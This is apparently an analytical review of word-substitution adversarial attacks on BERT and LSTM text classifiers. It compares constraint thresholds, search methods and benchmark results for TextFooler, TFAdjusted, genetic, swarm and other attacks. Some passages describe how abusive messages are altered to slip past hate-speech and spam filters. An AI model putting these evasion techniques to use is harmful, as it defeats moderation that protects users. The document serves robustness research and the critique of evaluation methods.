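Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that would produce texts people accepted. They first showed judges pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They used the answers to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between word vectors, compared with TextFooler's minimum of 0.5 in practice.

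With the word threshold fixed at 0.9, people rated 100 texts generated at each of five minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98 they agreed, on average, that the texts preserved the original meaning. LanguageTool was then added to reject any swap that introduced a grammatical error. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's greedy search and applies the stricter constraints at every step.

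It is unclear which encoder the 0.98 similarity threshold applies to. In the paper, the similarity comes from a BERT sentence encoder, but in the description that accompanies their code, Morris and colleagues attribute the same threshold to the Universal Sentence Encoder. Two encoders can give the same pair of texts quite different scores, so reusing the threshold with the wrong encoder changes the constraint.

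The results below are for BERT classifiers. Each cell gives TextFooler's figure, then TFAdjusted's.

| Dataset | Attack success rate (%) | Meaning preserved (1–5) | Texts with new grammatical errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 → 13.9 | 3.41 → 4.06 | 52.8 → 0 |
| Yelp | 93.2 → 5.3 | 3.05 → 3.94 | 61.2 → 0 |
| MR | 86.6 → 10.6 | 3.37 → 4.18 | 28.3 → 0 |
| SNLI | 94.5 → 7.2 | not rated | 26.7 → 0 |
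| MNLI | 95.1 → 14.8 | not rated | 20.1 → 0 |

The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. On MR, judges could now tell real texts from altered ones only 58.8% of the time. The search method isn't the main reason for the low success rates, since even genetic search, which takes much more computation, reached only 12.0% on MR under the same constraints.

The ratings improved, but Yelp stayed slightly below the standard of 4. An average of about 4 means some individual texts probably fell short. The grammar results are zero because the attack used LanguageTool as a filter and Morris and colleagues then measured grammar with the same tool. A human proofreader might still find errors.

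Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to current synonym attacks when the changes preserve meaning and grammar. That is probably right for very close synonyms, but strict thresholds also reject some good perturbations. On MR, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film" and flipped the predicted label. TFAdjusted found no adversarial example for that review, although many readers would accept the change. It also found none for a review in which TextFooler had changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and there the stricter thresholds were clearly right.

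The true share of inputs with a valid synonym attack is uncertain because TextFooler's 86.6% success rate on MR includes many invalid texts, while TFAdjusted's 10.6% leaves out some valid ones. Narrowing the range would require asking people to judge the texts that the constraints rejected as well as those that passed. Later critics have called the constraints in benchmarks too strict.

*On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints*, by TextAttack's developers, recommends thresholds based on human judgement. But the library's TextFooler recipe still has the original loose constraints, so anyone who uses it to test a model's robustness has to tighten them first.

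### Which constraint matters most

Morris and colleagues removed one constraint at a time from TFAdjusted and reran it to find out which one reduced the success rate most. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| Word similarity | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
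| Grammar check | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |

(The figure for the full attack on MNLI is 14.3% here and 14.8% in the main results. They don't explain the difference.)

Removing the word-similarity rule alone restores most of the lost success. On IMDB, even with the strict sentence threshold and the grammar check, the attack does slightly better than TextFooler, which requires a word similarity of at least 0.5. The sentence threshold of 0.98 evidently restricts the attack very little on these reviews, perhaps because changing a few words in a 200-word text barely moves its vector.

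The grammar check seems to add almost nothing in this table, but only because the other two constraints are so strict. Words with a similarity of 0.9 may rarely introduce errors that the check would catch. Under TextFooler's looser rules, more than half of the altered IMDB reviews had new grammatical errors, so the same check would have rejected many of them. Removing one constraint at a time shows what each adds to the others, which can be much less than its effect alone.

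### The missing π and other threshold errors

A threshold's effect depends on the formula used to compute the score. TextFooler's sentence-similarity rule uses angular similarity, which TextAttack computes as 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the sentence vectors in radians. According to a comment in TextAttack's TextFooler recipe, the original code left out the division by π and computed 1 − θ. When a user asked about this formula on GitHub, the reply was that the code came from the Universal Sentence Encoder's official code.

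The missing π changes the meaning of the 0.5 threshold. With the correct formula, 1 − θ/π ≥ 0.5 allows any angle up to π/2 (90 degrees), where the cosine similarity is 0, so the rule would reject almost nothing. The original code required 1 − θ ≥ 0.5, which allows only angles up to 0.5 radians (28.6 degrees), or a cosine similarity of at least 0.88.

The error therefore made TextFooler stricter than a threshold of 0.5 would be under the correct formula. Correcting the formula but keeping the threshold would have made the constraint nearly meaningless and probably raised the success rate. TextAttack avoids this by also converting the threshold to 1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.841, which still allows angles of up to 28.6 degrees.

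BAE inherited the error, and TextAttack's correction seems to have introduced another. The BAE paper gives a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8. Without the π, a threshold of 0.8 allows an angle of 0.2 radians. TextAttack's developers converted this to an angular similarity of 1 − 0.2/π ≈ 0.936, but the recipe applies that number to cosine similarity, so there are now three versions of the same constraint.

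| Version of BAE's rule | Largest angle allowed | Minimum cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| As the paper describes it | 36.9° | 0.80 |
| As the original code applied it | 11.5° | 0.98 |
| As TextAttack's recipe applies it | 20.6° | 0.94 |

The recipe allows almost twice the angle that the original code did. If Morris and colleagues used this setting, it may help explain why BAE did 4 to 16 points better in their tests than in its own paper. But the recipe also compares each perturbation with the original text, which is usually a stricter test than the comparison in BAE's code, which used the text just before the latest swap.

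Word thresholds can be just as hard to compare, because some attacks state a minimum cosine similarity and others a maximum distance. For vectors of length 1, one converts into the other:

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

The genetic attack allows a squared distance of up to 0.5, which is the same as a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. TextFooler requires a cosine similarity of only 0.5, which allows a squared distance of up to 1, twice as much. TextFooler's limit is therefore much looser, even though both limits are given as 0.5.

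### Language models as judges of meaning

Some recent studies use a large language model to judge whether a change has preserved the meaning. This removes the encoder's formula, but researchers usually still choose a threshold. In the attack from *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), one language model writes the altered sentence and another scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. Raising the minimum score keeps the altered sentence closer to the original but makes the attack fail more often, because it has a limited number of attempts.

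The wording of the question matters for these judges too. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) tests how sensitive their similarity scores are, using a scale from 0 to 100 where scores above 75 mean "nearly identical or identical semantic meaning". A model might put two long reviews in that band even if one crucial word has changed, just as people may call sentences similar because they share most of their words. For an attack, it would make more sense to ask whether the change preserves the meaning or the correct label.

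*CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), an attack that rewrites claims to get them past misinformation detectors, addresses part of this problem by using a language model to check whether the central assertion has survived. After comparing automatic measures with human judgements, *CAMOUFLAGE* concludes that the embedding scores capture overall similarity rather than whether that assertion survives, and that no single measure is enough.

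Its human judges agreed perfectly on whether the rewritten claims were coherent, but they agreed less on whether the meaning was the same, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.61 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). An automatic judge of meaning therefore can't match all of them.

*perturber* (2026), a service that generates altered texts, reported a different result for embeddings. In its evaluation, Llama-3.3-70B judged 313 pairs of texts, and cosine similarity between embeddings largely followed its judgments. Edit distance was almost unrelated to them, so the evaluation used it as a second measure to make sure that the judge wasn't simply approving texts that had hardly changed. The two findings may be compatible, since embeddings could reflect which kinds of change tend to preserve meaning and still miss a changed assertion in a particular claim.

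The language-model judge in *perturber* gave low scores to texts with altered characters, even though a human reader can recover the original meaning. Zeng and colleagues found the same problem when the Universal Sentence Encoder scored texts with look-alike letters. Replacing the encoder with a language model may therefore not solve the problem for misspelling attacks.

### Do attackers need to hide their changes?

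All this work assumes that attackers care about quality. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that many real attackers don't. Someone posting an abusive message needs to get it past a filter and have people understand it, but it doesn't matter if readers notice the odd spelling.

In one example, PWWS attacks a crude sentence about a toaster by replacing "toaster" with "wassailer" and "place" with "topographic", so the sentence no longer makes sense. A real attacker would split the swear word with a space and add "peace peace peace" at the end. This looks strange but keeps the message intact.

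Chen and colleagues accordingly rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful message and using few queries above making small changes and keeping the text fluent. Their attack, ROCKET, adds distracting words to the text and then makes random character edits, using only the detector's decisions and not its confidence scores. On one hate-speech dataset, it succeeded on 72.4% of inputs with an average of 18.5 queries, compared with 10.4% and 78 queries for TextFooler.

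ROCKET did poorly elsewhere, with a success rate of 1.1% on one spam dataset, though none of the other attacks did much better there. Its advantage on hate speech doesn't show that its search is better, because its changes are so different from TextFooler's. DeepWordBug gives a cleaner comparison, because Chen and colleagues ran it with two values of a setting that seems to limit the number of edits. Raising the value from 5 to 25 increased its success rate on the same hate-speech data from 56.4% to 85.4%, with almost the same number of queries.

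The disagreement with Morris and colleagues is smaller than the title of the Chen paper suggests. Both groups want to preserve meaning, at least the part the attacker cares about. They differ over grammar, overlap and suspicion, but Morris and colleagues already allowed for different scenarios here and write that their own constraints won't suit every attack. Someone submitting a plagiarized paper needs correct grammar as well as text that fools the plagiarism checker. People who download an illegally shared document may know that someone altered it to evade a filter and not mind, as long as they can still read it.

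Chen and colleagues also concede that spam and fake news work better if they look natural. Tonni and colleagues add fake reviews and phishing emails, which must convince a reader after getting past a filter. These examples are evidence against the claim that quality is always secondary, but they don't resolve the complaint that researchers impose the same constraints whatever the attacker wants. A low success rate under TFAdjusted's rules is good news for a company worried about fake reviews, but very little evidence of whether a hate-speech filter can cope with "fuc king".

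### Adversarial training with the stricter examples

The quality of adversarial examples also matters for adversarial training, because training on an altered text that no longer deserves its original label teaches the model something false. Morris and colleagues tested whether stricter constraints would improve adversarial training. From the 9,595 texts in the MR training set, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted only 825. They added each set to a copy of the training data and trained BERT on each for ten epochs (passes through the data), with five random seeds.

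TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered test texts, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set significantly changed how well the model resisted the two attacks. However, TextFooler's set was nine times as large, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the examples' quality from the effect of their number. A random sample of 825 TextFooler examples would have made the comparison fairer.

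The robustness result contradicts the finding by Jin and colleagues that training on TextFooler's examples raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between random seeds, and even between epochs of the same run, and suggest that the earlier gain may have come from a single lucky run.

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked whether training on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, protects a model against realistic attacks. For text, they counted DeepWordBug as unrealistic and TextFooler and PWWS as realistic, and found that the unrealistic examples gave only limited protection. The human ratings make this division doubtful. A reader can usually repair a typo like "Artsit", but can't easily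 recover "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" from TextFooler's version.

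## Did TextFooler's gain come from better search or looser constraints?

In *Reevaluating*, Morris and colleagues concluded that TextFooler beat the genetic attack because its constraints were looser, and that its search method was slightly worse. A small experiment that ran both search methods under the same constraints supports the conclusion about search well. The claim that constraints explain the whole gain has weaker support, because the published results for the two attacks also involved different victim models and, on SNLI, different goals.

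### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. TextFooler's published success rates are higher than the genetic attack's, by 2.7 points on IMDB and 25.8 on SNLI.
2. TextFooler has a different search method and different constraints.
3. Under the same constraints, genetic search succeeds at least as often as TextFooler's greedy search.
4. Therefore better search can't explain the higher success rates, and looser constraints must.

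The first premise is correct, but Jin and colleagues never claimed that their search was the reason for TextFooler's gain. They presented TextFooler as a strong baseline and compared it with two other attacks. On IMDB, an attack that misspells words reached 86.7%. On Yelp, an earlier greedy word-replacement attack reached 74.8%, while TextFooler reached 97.8%. They don't report running either attack under TextFooler's constraints.

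To support the second premise, Morris and colleagues cite the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute, which is 0.5 for TextFooler and 0.75 for the genetic attack. The 0.5 comes from TextFooler's code, but the TextFooler paper gives the minimum as 0.7, which would make the two rules almost the same.

Other rules differ much more. On a nine-word SNLI hypothesis, the genetic attack may change up to two words, with at most 8 candidates for each. That allows at most 9 × 8 + 36 × 64 = 2,376 perturbations, where 36 is the number of pairs of words. TextFooler has 50 candidates per word and no limit on how many words it can change, so it could produce up to 51⁹ − 1, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁵, perturbations before its filters reject any.

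The genetic attack makes up to 9,920 queries per input, although it wastes some on texts that exceed the word limit. Many of its failures on SNLI therefore probably occurred because the search space contained no adversarial example.

TextFooler's constraints are not looser in every respect, since it checks parts of speech and sentence similarity and the genetic attack doesn't. People also rated TextFooler's outputs higher for preserving meaning, though the ratings came from attacks on different victim models.

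### The two-by-two experiment

To test the third premise, Morris and colleagues combined each search method with TextFooler's constraints and with those of TFAdjusted, their stricter version of TextFooler based on human judgements. They ran all four attacks on a BERT classifier with 1,000 inputs from MR.

| Constraints | Search method | Attack success rate | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
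| TextFooler | Greedy, by word importance | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted | Greedy, by word importance | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

Changing from greedy to genetic search adds 3.9 points under TextFooler's constraints and 1.4 under TFAdjusted's. Changing from TFAdjusted's constraints to TextFooler's adds 80.5 points with greedy search and 83.0 with genetic search.

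The experiment doesn't show that constraints are always twenty times as important as search, because the size of each effect depends on the options compared. Constraint thresholds halfway between the two sets would have produced a smaller constraint effect, and including a very weak search method would have produced a larger search effect.

Even 3.9 points can matter to someone who wants to find as many errors as possible, because it reduces the share of failed attacks from 8.9% to 5.0%. The genetic search's texts were also no worse in quality than the greedy search's. Under TFAdjusted's constraints, people rated them 4.11 on average for preserving meaning, compared with 4.06 for the greedy search's.

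The disadvantage of genetic search is that it used 42 times as many queries as greedy search under TextFooler's constraints and 164 times as many under TFAdjusted's. TFAdjusted's constraints leave fewer valid substitutes, so greedy search soon runs out of options, while genetic search continues for all 20 generations on the many inputs where it never succeeds. These counts probably include cached repeats, so fewer calls would have reached the model.

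The 91.1% for TextFooler doesn't match the 86.6% that Morris and colleagues give for the same attack on MR in their main results. The lower figure and their figures for IMDB and Yelp equal the success rates implied by the accuracies in the TextFooler paper, so they probably took all three from there. The 4.5-point difference is larger than either search effect, so comparing a new run of one search with a published figure for the other would have been a serious problem. Morris and colleagues avoided this by running both searches themselves.

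### Could the search differences be chance?

If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n inputs, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Under TFAdjusted's constraints, the standard error is 1.4 points, the same size as the difference itself, so chance could easily have produced the difference. Under TextFooler's constraints, the standard error is 1.1 points. The difference there is 3.9 points, about 3.4 times the standard error, and chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand experiments. Both standard errors would be about 8% larger if TextAttack skipped the inputs that BERT already got wrong, perhaps one in seven.

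However, both searches presumably attacked the same inputs, so the samples aren't independent, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many inputs only one of the two searches solved. Under TFAdjusted's constraints, genetic search solved about 14 more inputs than greedy search. If it solved everything that greedy search did and 14 more, the advantage is almost certainly real. If the two searches had different outcomes on more than about 50 inputs, the advantage could still be due to chance. Morris and colleagues don't report the overlap. The randomness of genetic search also adds some uncertainty.

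The argument requires only that greedy search isn't much better than genetic search. If we treat the samples as independent, the 95% confidence interval under TFAdjusted's constraints runs from greedy search being 4.2 points worse to 1.4 points better. An advantage of 1.4 points would be far too small to explain the gap on SNLI, though it could account for half of the much smaller gap on IMDB.

### What the experiment leaves open

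Neither set of constraints in the experiment was the genetic attack's own. To see how much this matters, write A(s, c) for the success rate of search method s under constraints c. TextFooler's gain is then the sum of two changes:

A(greedy, TextFooler's) − A(genetic, genetic attack's)
= [A(greedy, TextFooler's) − A(genetic, TextFooler's)]
+ [A(genetic, TextFooler's) − A(genetic, genetic attack's)]

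The first bracket, the effect of changing the search, was −3.9 points on MR. If it's negative in general, the second bracket must be larger than the whole gain. Morris and colleagues didn't measure the second bracket, but only the first is needed to tell whether better search helped TextFooler.

The equation holds only if everything else stays the same. The published figures also differed in victim model and, on SNLI, in goal, so ruling out search doesn't leave constraints as the only explanation.

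Changing the search first, under the genetic attack's own constraints, might give a different answer. The closest evidence comes from Alzantot and colleagues, who tested a greedy baseline that did far worse than genetic search on IMDB. They didn't run it on SNLI because, they say, it can't succeed there within the word limit. But this baseline picks words at random, while TextFooler ranks them by importance.

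That ranking can matter a lot when an attack may change only a few words. Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random order and kept the share of changed words the same. The success rate against BERT, calculated from their accuracies, fell from 87% to 21% on MR and from 96% to 34% on SNLI. Ranked greedy search might therefore have done much better than the baseline under the genetic attack's word limit, but the two-by-two experiment had no such limit at either level.

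A tight limit on how many words can be changed also makes it harder for any search to succeed. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) tested several search methods and found that limits as low as three words reduced both their success rates and their query counts. On IMDB, though, the genetic attack's 20% limit would have made little difference to TextFooler, which changed only 5.1% of the words on average.

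Another reason TFAdjusted's constraints are a weak test of search is that they leave few substitutes to choose from, so even a much better search would have little room to show its advantage. Berger and colleagues counted the neighbours that words have in the embedding space at TFAdjusted's minimum similarity of 0.9. Words had 0.72 neighbours on average, and those with at least one had an average of 2.63, so only about a quarter of the words had any.

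Finally, the experiment used one victim model and one dataset, and neither matches the settings in which TextFooler had beaten the genetic attack. The third premise, however, seems to hold more widely. In a larger benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, genetic search had a higher success rate than TextFooler's greedy search in 14 of 15 comparisons that held the search space constant. The exception was BERT on Yelp with HowNet substitutes.

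### The Metropolis-Hastings attack

Yoo and colleagues consider another comparison with the genetic attack worse than TextFooler's. The attack comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, work first published in 2019. It uses Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a statistical method that proposes one random change at a time and accepts it with probability

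α = min{ 1, π(x′)g(x | x′) / (π(x)g(x′ | x)) }

Here g(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x, and π(x) is proportional to a language model's probability for the text times the victim model's probability for a wrong label. The search therefore favours texts that are fluent and close to fooling the model. But fluency only affects the odds of acceptance, so the search can still accept a clumsy text if it makes the wrong label much more likely.

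The attack also proposes different changes. For each position, it takes the 30 words that two language models rate most likely, regardless of meaning. The black-box version can also insert and delete words, while a white-box version only replaces words and uses gradients to help choose them. The table shows success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Dataset | Genetic attack | Metropolis-Hastings, black-box | Metropolis-Hastings, white-box |
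|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 98.7% (1,428) | 98.7% (1,372) | 99.9% (748) |
| SNLI | 76.8% (972) | 86.6% (682) | 88.6% (525) |

On IMDB, the black-box version ties with the genetic attack and needs about 4% fewer queries. On SNLI, it leads by 9.8 points. That lead is about four standard errors with 500 inputs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The lack of a rule about meaning is a much more likely explanation. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the hypothesis is that a male has a device near his mouth. The attack changed the hypothesis to "a man has a device near his car", and the victim model's prediction changed from entailment to neutral. Neutral is the correct label for the new hypothesis, so the attack was counted as a success even though the model was right.

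Zhang and colleagues use this pair to illustrate how their attack can change the meaning, and they suggest limits on word similarity as future work. They don't report how many of their successful attacks on SNLI change the meaning. Volunteers checked the labels of 40 examples on IMDB and confirmed 99.2% of the black-box attack's outputs as real errors, but on SNLI they only ranked fluency.

Yoo and colleagues criticized Zhang and colleagues' attack for having no constraints to preserve meaning. That criticism is right for SNLI but a little too strong for IMDB, where the attack couldn't alter sentiment words, such as "great", or negations, such as "not". This restriction may be why so many of the IMDB examples were valid.

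They also seem to have run the genetic attack themselves, since their figures for it differ from the published ones. Their comparison therefore probably used the same victim models for both attacks, unlike the TextFooler comparison. Yoo and colleagues left the genetic attack out of their benchmark because they couldn't replicate its results. They give no details, so it's hard to tell whether the original work or the replication was at fault.

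### How common is the problem?

Yoo and colleagues write that studies proposing new search algorithms "often also propose a slightly altered search space". For example, TextFooler, PWWS, the swarm attack and the Metropolis-Hastings attack all combined a new search with different substitutes or constraints.

It's less clear that researchers often fail to control for the change when they compare attacks. Yoo and colleagues discuss four papers and criticize two of them. They say the other two, which introduced PWWS and the swarm attack, made comparisons in consistent search spaces but tested too few search methods. Four papers are too few to estimate how common the failure is, and nobody seems to have counted it across the literature.

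The swarm paper, *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, supports part of the critics' case. It analyses the substitutes and the search separately, and attributes the high success rates of attacks with HowNet words to the larger number of substitutes HowNet provides.

*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) is a later example of better practice. It compares its search with four earlier attacks, using each attack's search space. Its versions of those spaces aren't exact. For example, it adds a minimum sentence similarity of 0.84 to the swarm attack, which TextAttack's recipe for that attack doesn't include. The comparison of search methods is still fair as long as both searches followed the added rule.

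### The same complaint elsewhere in machine learning

Morris and colleagues connect the TextFooler case to a wider criticism in Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). One of the four trends it describes is a failure to identify where an improvement comes from. Researchers propose several changes at once without testing them separately, and readers may conclude that all the changes are necessary when only one made a difference. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that peer reviewers' preference for technical novelty encourages this.

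Their main example is a study of neural language models by Melis et al., which found that published improvements credited to new network designs came from better tuning of settings such as the learning rate. When all the models were tuned equally well, the LSTM, a design hardly changed since 1997, did best.

The problem is worse for text attacks in one respect. Better tuning still produces a better language model, because the test stays the same. Looser constraints change the test by allowing more texts to count as adversarial examples, so an attack's success rate can rise even if the attack is no better at finding valid ones.

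The usual remedy is an ablation study, which removes one part of a method at a time. Lipton and Steinhardt caution that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and for TextFooler it was not sufficient. Jin and colleagues removed the importance ranking and the sentence-similarity rule in separate tests, which showed how much each part contributed to TextFooler but not why TextFooler beat the genetic attack. To find that out, they would have had to exchange parts between the two attacks, which was much harder before toolkits such as TextAttack existed.

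## Search methods compared in the same search space

The two-by-two experiment covered two search methods, one victim model and one dataset. In November 2020, Yoo and colleagues presented a much larger comparison of ten search methods and variants in 15 scenarios, keeping the search space the same within each scenario. The best search typically had a success rate about five percentage points higher than the black-box ranking that needed the fewest queries, although in one scenario the gap was 29 points. Changing the search space usually affected the success rate much more.

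### The design

Yoo and colleagues built each search space from a source of substitute words and a set of constraints.

| Search space | Substitutes | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted | Nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity, BERTScore, part of speech |
| HowNet | Words with matching sememes | BERTScore, part of speech |
| WordNet | Synonyms | Universal Sentence Encoder similarity, part of speech |

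BERTScore compares two texts token by token, using vectors that depend on each token's context. Word similarity, BERTScore and sentence similarity must all be at least 0.9, because Morris and colleagues had found that high thresholds preserve meaning better. The HowNet and WordNet spaces have no word-similarity rule, since the embeddings may lack some of the words in those spaces. Yoo and colleagues assumed that substitutes from a curated knowledge base would be close enough in meaning without this rule.

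In all three spaces, a search may change each word only once and cannot change stop words. The ten searches are plain greedy search, beam search of widths 4 and 8, the genetic algorithm, particle swarm optimization, and importance ranking with five ways of ordering the words.

Yoo and colleagues attacked two victim models, BERT and an LSTM, using 1,000 inputs each from Yelp and SNLI and 500 from MR. They report training both models on all three datasets but give no results for the LSTM on SNLI. That leaves five combinations of model and dataset, or 15 scenarios across the three search spaces. The main runs had no query budget, so each search continued until it succeeded or ran out of options.

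### What a better search adds

These are the results for BERT on Yelp with WordNet synonyms. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Search method | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking by unknown token | 55.3% | 232 |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Beam of width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 |

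The swarm search's success rate on the reviews was almost 20 percentage points higher than importance ranking's, but it needed 125 times as many queries. Plain greedy search gained the first eight points with about 1,250 more queries per success. Going from beam search to the swarm gained the last eight points and took another 19,000 queries per success. The genetic algorithm had a lower success rate than greedy search here and used more than five times as many queries.

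The next table covers all 15 scenarios. Each cell gives the success rate of ranking by unknown token, then the highest rate any search reached in the same space, both in percent.

| Victim model and dataset | Counter-fitted | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 33.2 → 47.2 | 55.3 → 74.9 | 92.3 → 96.6 |
| BERT, MR | 17.8 → 21.8 | 55.6 → 65.8 | 53.6 → 82.4 |
| BERT, SNLI | 19.3 → 20.1 | 47.3 → 52.6 | 85.1 → 89.4 |
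| LSTM, Yelp | 49.3 → 54.9 | 75.8 → 84.4 | 95.2 → 98.8 |
| LSTM, MR | 35.8 → 39.0 | 72.0 → 76.6 | 81.0 → 89.0 |

The median difference is 5.3 points, with a range of 0.8 to 28.8. On SNLI with counter-fitted substitutes, the search method hardly matters because the search space is so small. Greedy search needed an average of seven queries per success, so the inputs it succeeded on probably had only about six possible single-word changes. On Yelp with HowNet, adversarial examples are so common that most of the searches find one.

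The search method matters most when adversarial examples exist but are hard to find. For BERT on MR with HowNet, ranking by unknown token succeeded on 53.6% of inputs, while particle swarm search succeeded on 82.4%. With 500 inputs, that difference is about ten standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

An attacker can get most of this gain without a swarm, though. In the same scenario, PWWS ranking reached 73.6% and greedy search 78.6%. Both test the available substitutes before deciding which word to change, while ranking by unknown token can begin with important words whose substitutes do little harm. The BERTScore rule may make this mistake worse. It applies to the whole text, so each change uses up some of the permitted difference, and the rule may forbid changing a more useful word by the time the search reaches it. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why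 the LSTM's figures in the same space differ by just eight points.

The swarm was the most successful search in nine scenarios and tied for first in three, and the beam of width 8 was the most successful in the other three. Yoo and colleagues write that these were the top two searches for every model and dataset, which is nearly right. In a few scenarios the genetic algorithm or the narrower beam beat one of them, but always by less than a point.

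The success rate of swarm search was on average 1.2 percentage points higher than that of beam search with width 8. Nearly all of that advantage comes from Yelp, where the gap averaged 2.8 points, compared with 0.1 on the shorter texts.

Widening the beam also had diminishing returns. Replacing greedy search with a beam of width 4 added 1.6 points on average, and widening the beam from 4 to 8 added another 0.5 but nearly doubled the queries on long texts.

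### The effect of the search space

Greedy search against BERT on Yelp had a success rate of 39.5% in the counter-fitted space, 63.2% with WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet. Across the five combinations of model and dataset, its success rate was 45 to 68 percentage points higher with HowNet than in the counter-fitted space. Even a search that replaced words in random order with WordNet or HowNet substitutes always beat the best search in the counter-fitted space. A paper that introduced a poor search method together with a looser search space could therefore have reported a large improvement.

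The two-by-two experiment also found that the search method mattered much less than the constraints, but it kept the source of substitute words fixed. In the benchmark, no two search spaces differ in only one part. The counter-fitted and HowNet spaces use different substitutes, and only the counter-fitted space has a word-similarity constraint. HowNet and WordNet differ in their substitutes and in how they measure text similarity. The 54-point range on Yelp is therefore the combined effect of transformation and constraints.

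There is evidence that both the word-similarity rule and the source of substitutes contribute to the low success in the counter-fitted space. Removing the rule greatly raised TFAdjusted's success rate, so it probably explains much of the low success. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* notes that WordNet has no synonyms for many words, such as proper nouns, and only a few for others, while HowNet covers all kinds of words. That paper had already used a smaller version of the same design, testing every combination of three sources of substitutes and three search methods.

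Setting every threshold to 0.9 doesn't make the constraints equally strict, because the measures use different scales. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) makes this point about BERTScore and the Universal Sentence Encoder and tests how well each detects a change of meaning. Morris, a co-author of the benchmark, ran two attacks at a range of thresholds. One swapped synonyms to fool a classifier. The other swapped at least three words for their antonyms and tried to keep the similarity score above the threshold. As the threshold falls, a good constraint allows many of the synonym swaps before it allows many of the antonym swaps.

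The Universal Sentence Encoder did better than BERTScore against all nine victim models. With BERT on SNLI, it scored 0.730 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.590 for BERTScore. Morris calls BERTScore "nearly ineffectual" as a constraint. That seems too strong, because the two measures nearly tied with BERT on MR, at 0.383 and 0.382, and each attack covered only 100 inputs. Still, BERTScore is the HowNet space's only check on the meaning of the whole text, so some of the very high success rates there may come from attacks that changed the text's meaning.

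The word source alone also doesn't identify a search space. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, the only constraint on the WordNet space is a part-of-speech rule. The paper's WordNet success rates therefore aren't directly comparable with those from the benchmark, which also requires a sentence similarity of 0.9.

The choice of search method can change which space looks easier to attack. Against BERT on MR, ranking by unknown token did slightly better with WordNet (55.6%) than with HowNet (53.6%), but the swarm search did 17 points better with HowNet.

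### Success under a query budget

An attacker usually can't make unlimited queries, so Yoo and colleagues also plotted each search method's success rate against the query budget, up to 20,000 queries per input on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI.

On Yelp and MR, the importance-ranked searches reach fairly high success rates within a few queries. Greedy and beam search overtake them as the budget grows, while the genetic and swarm searches lag behind. The swarm search's high success rate on Yelp therefore depends on a very large budget. With WordNet, its successful attacks took 28,971 queries on average, so some of them must lie beyond the right edge of the plot.

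On SNLI, ranking the words first doesn't help. With counter-fitted substitutes, ranking by unknown token took 22 queries per success, compared with 5 for a random order and 7 for plain greedy search. Plain greedy search also had a slightly higher success rate than ranking by unknown token. The ranking alone seems to have used about 17 queries, roughly twice the number of words in an average hypothesis, which suggests that the search ranked the words of the premise as well.

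Two recent papers likewise report results at several budgets. *PivotAttack* gives success rates for budgets from 50 to 500 queries, with newer victim models such as a fine-tuned Qwen2.5. According to *PivotAttack* (2026), its lead over other attacks grows with the budget. In a comparison from *LBA* (2026), the order of two older attacks depends entirely on the budget:

| Attack | Tiny budget | Tight budget | Moderate budget |
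|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 42.5% | 75.2% | 78.4% |
| TextFooler | 26.2% | 74.7% | 96.1% |

TextBugger leads by 16 points under the smallest budget and trails by almost 18 under the largest, so a single success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the budget. The table doesn't show which search is better, because it compares whole attacks with different search spaces.

### Longer texts

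The plots of query count against text length agree with the expected growth, which is linear for importance ranking and quadratic for greedy and beam search. The averages for BERT with WordNet show the practical effect, since Yelp reviews are about 7.6 times as long as MR sentences.

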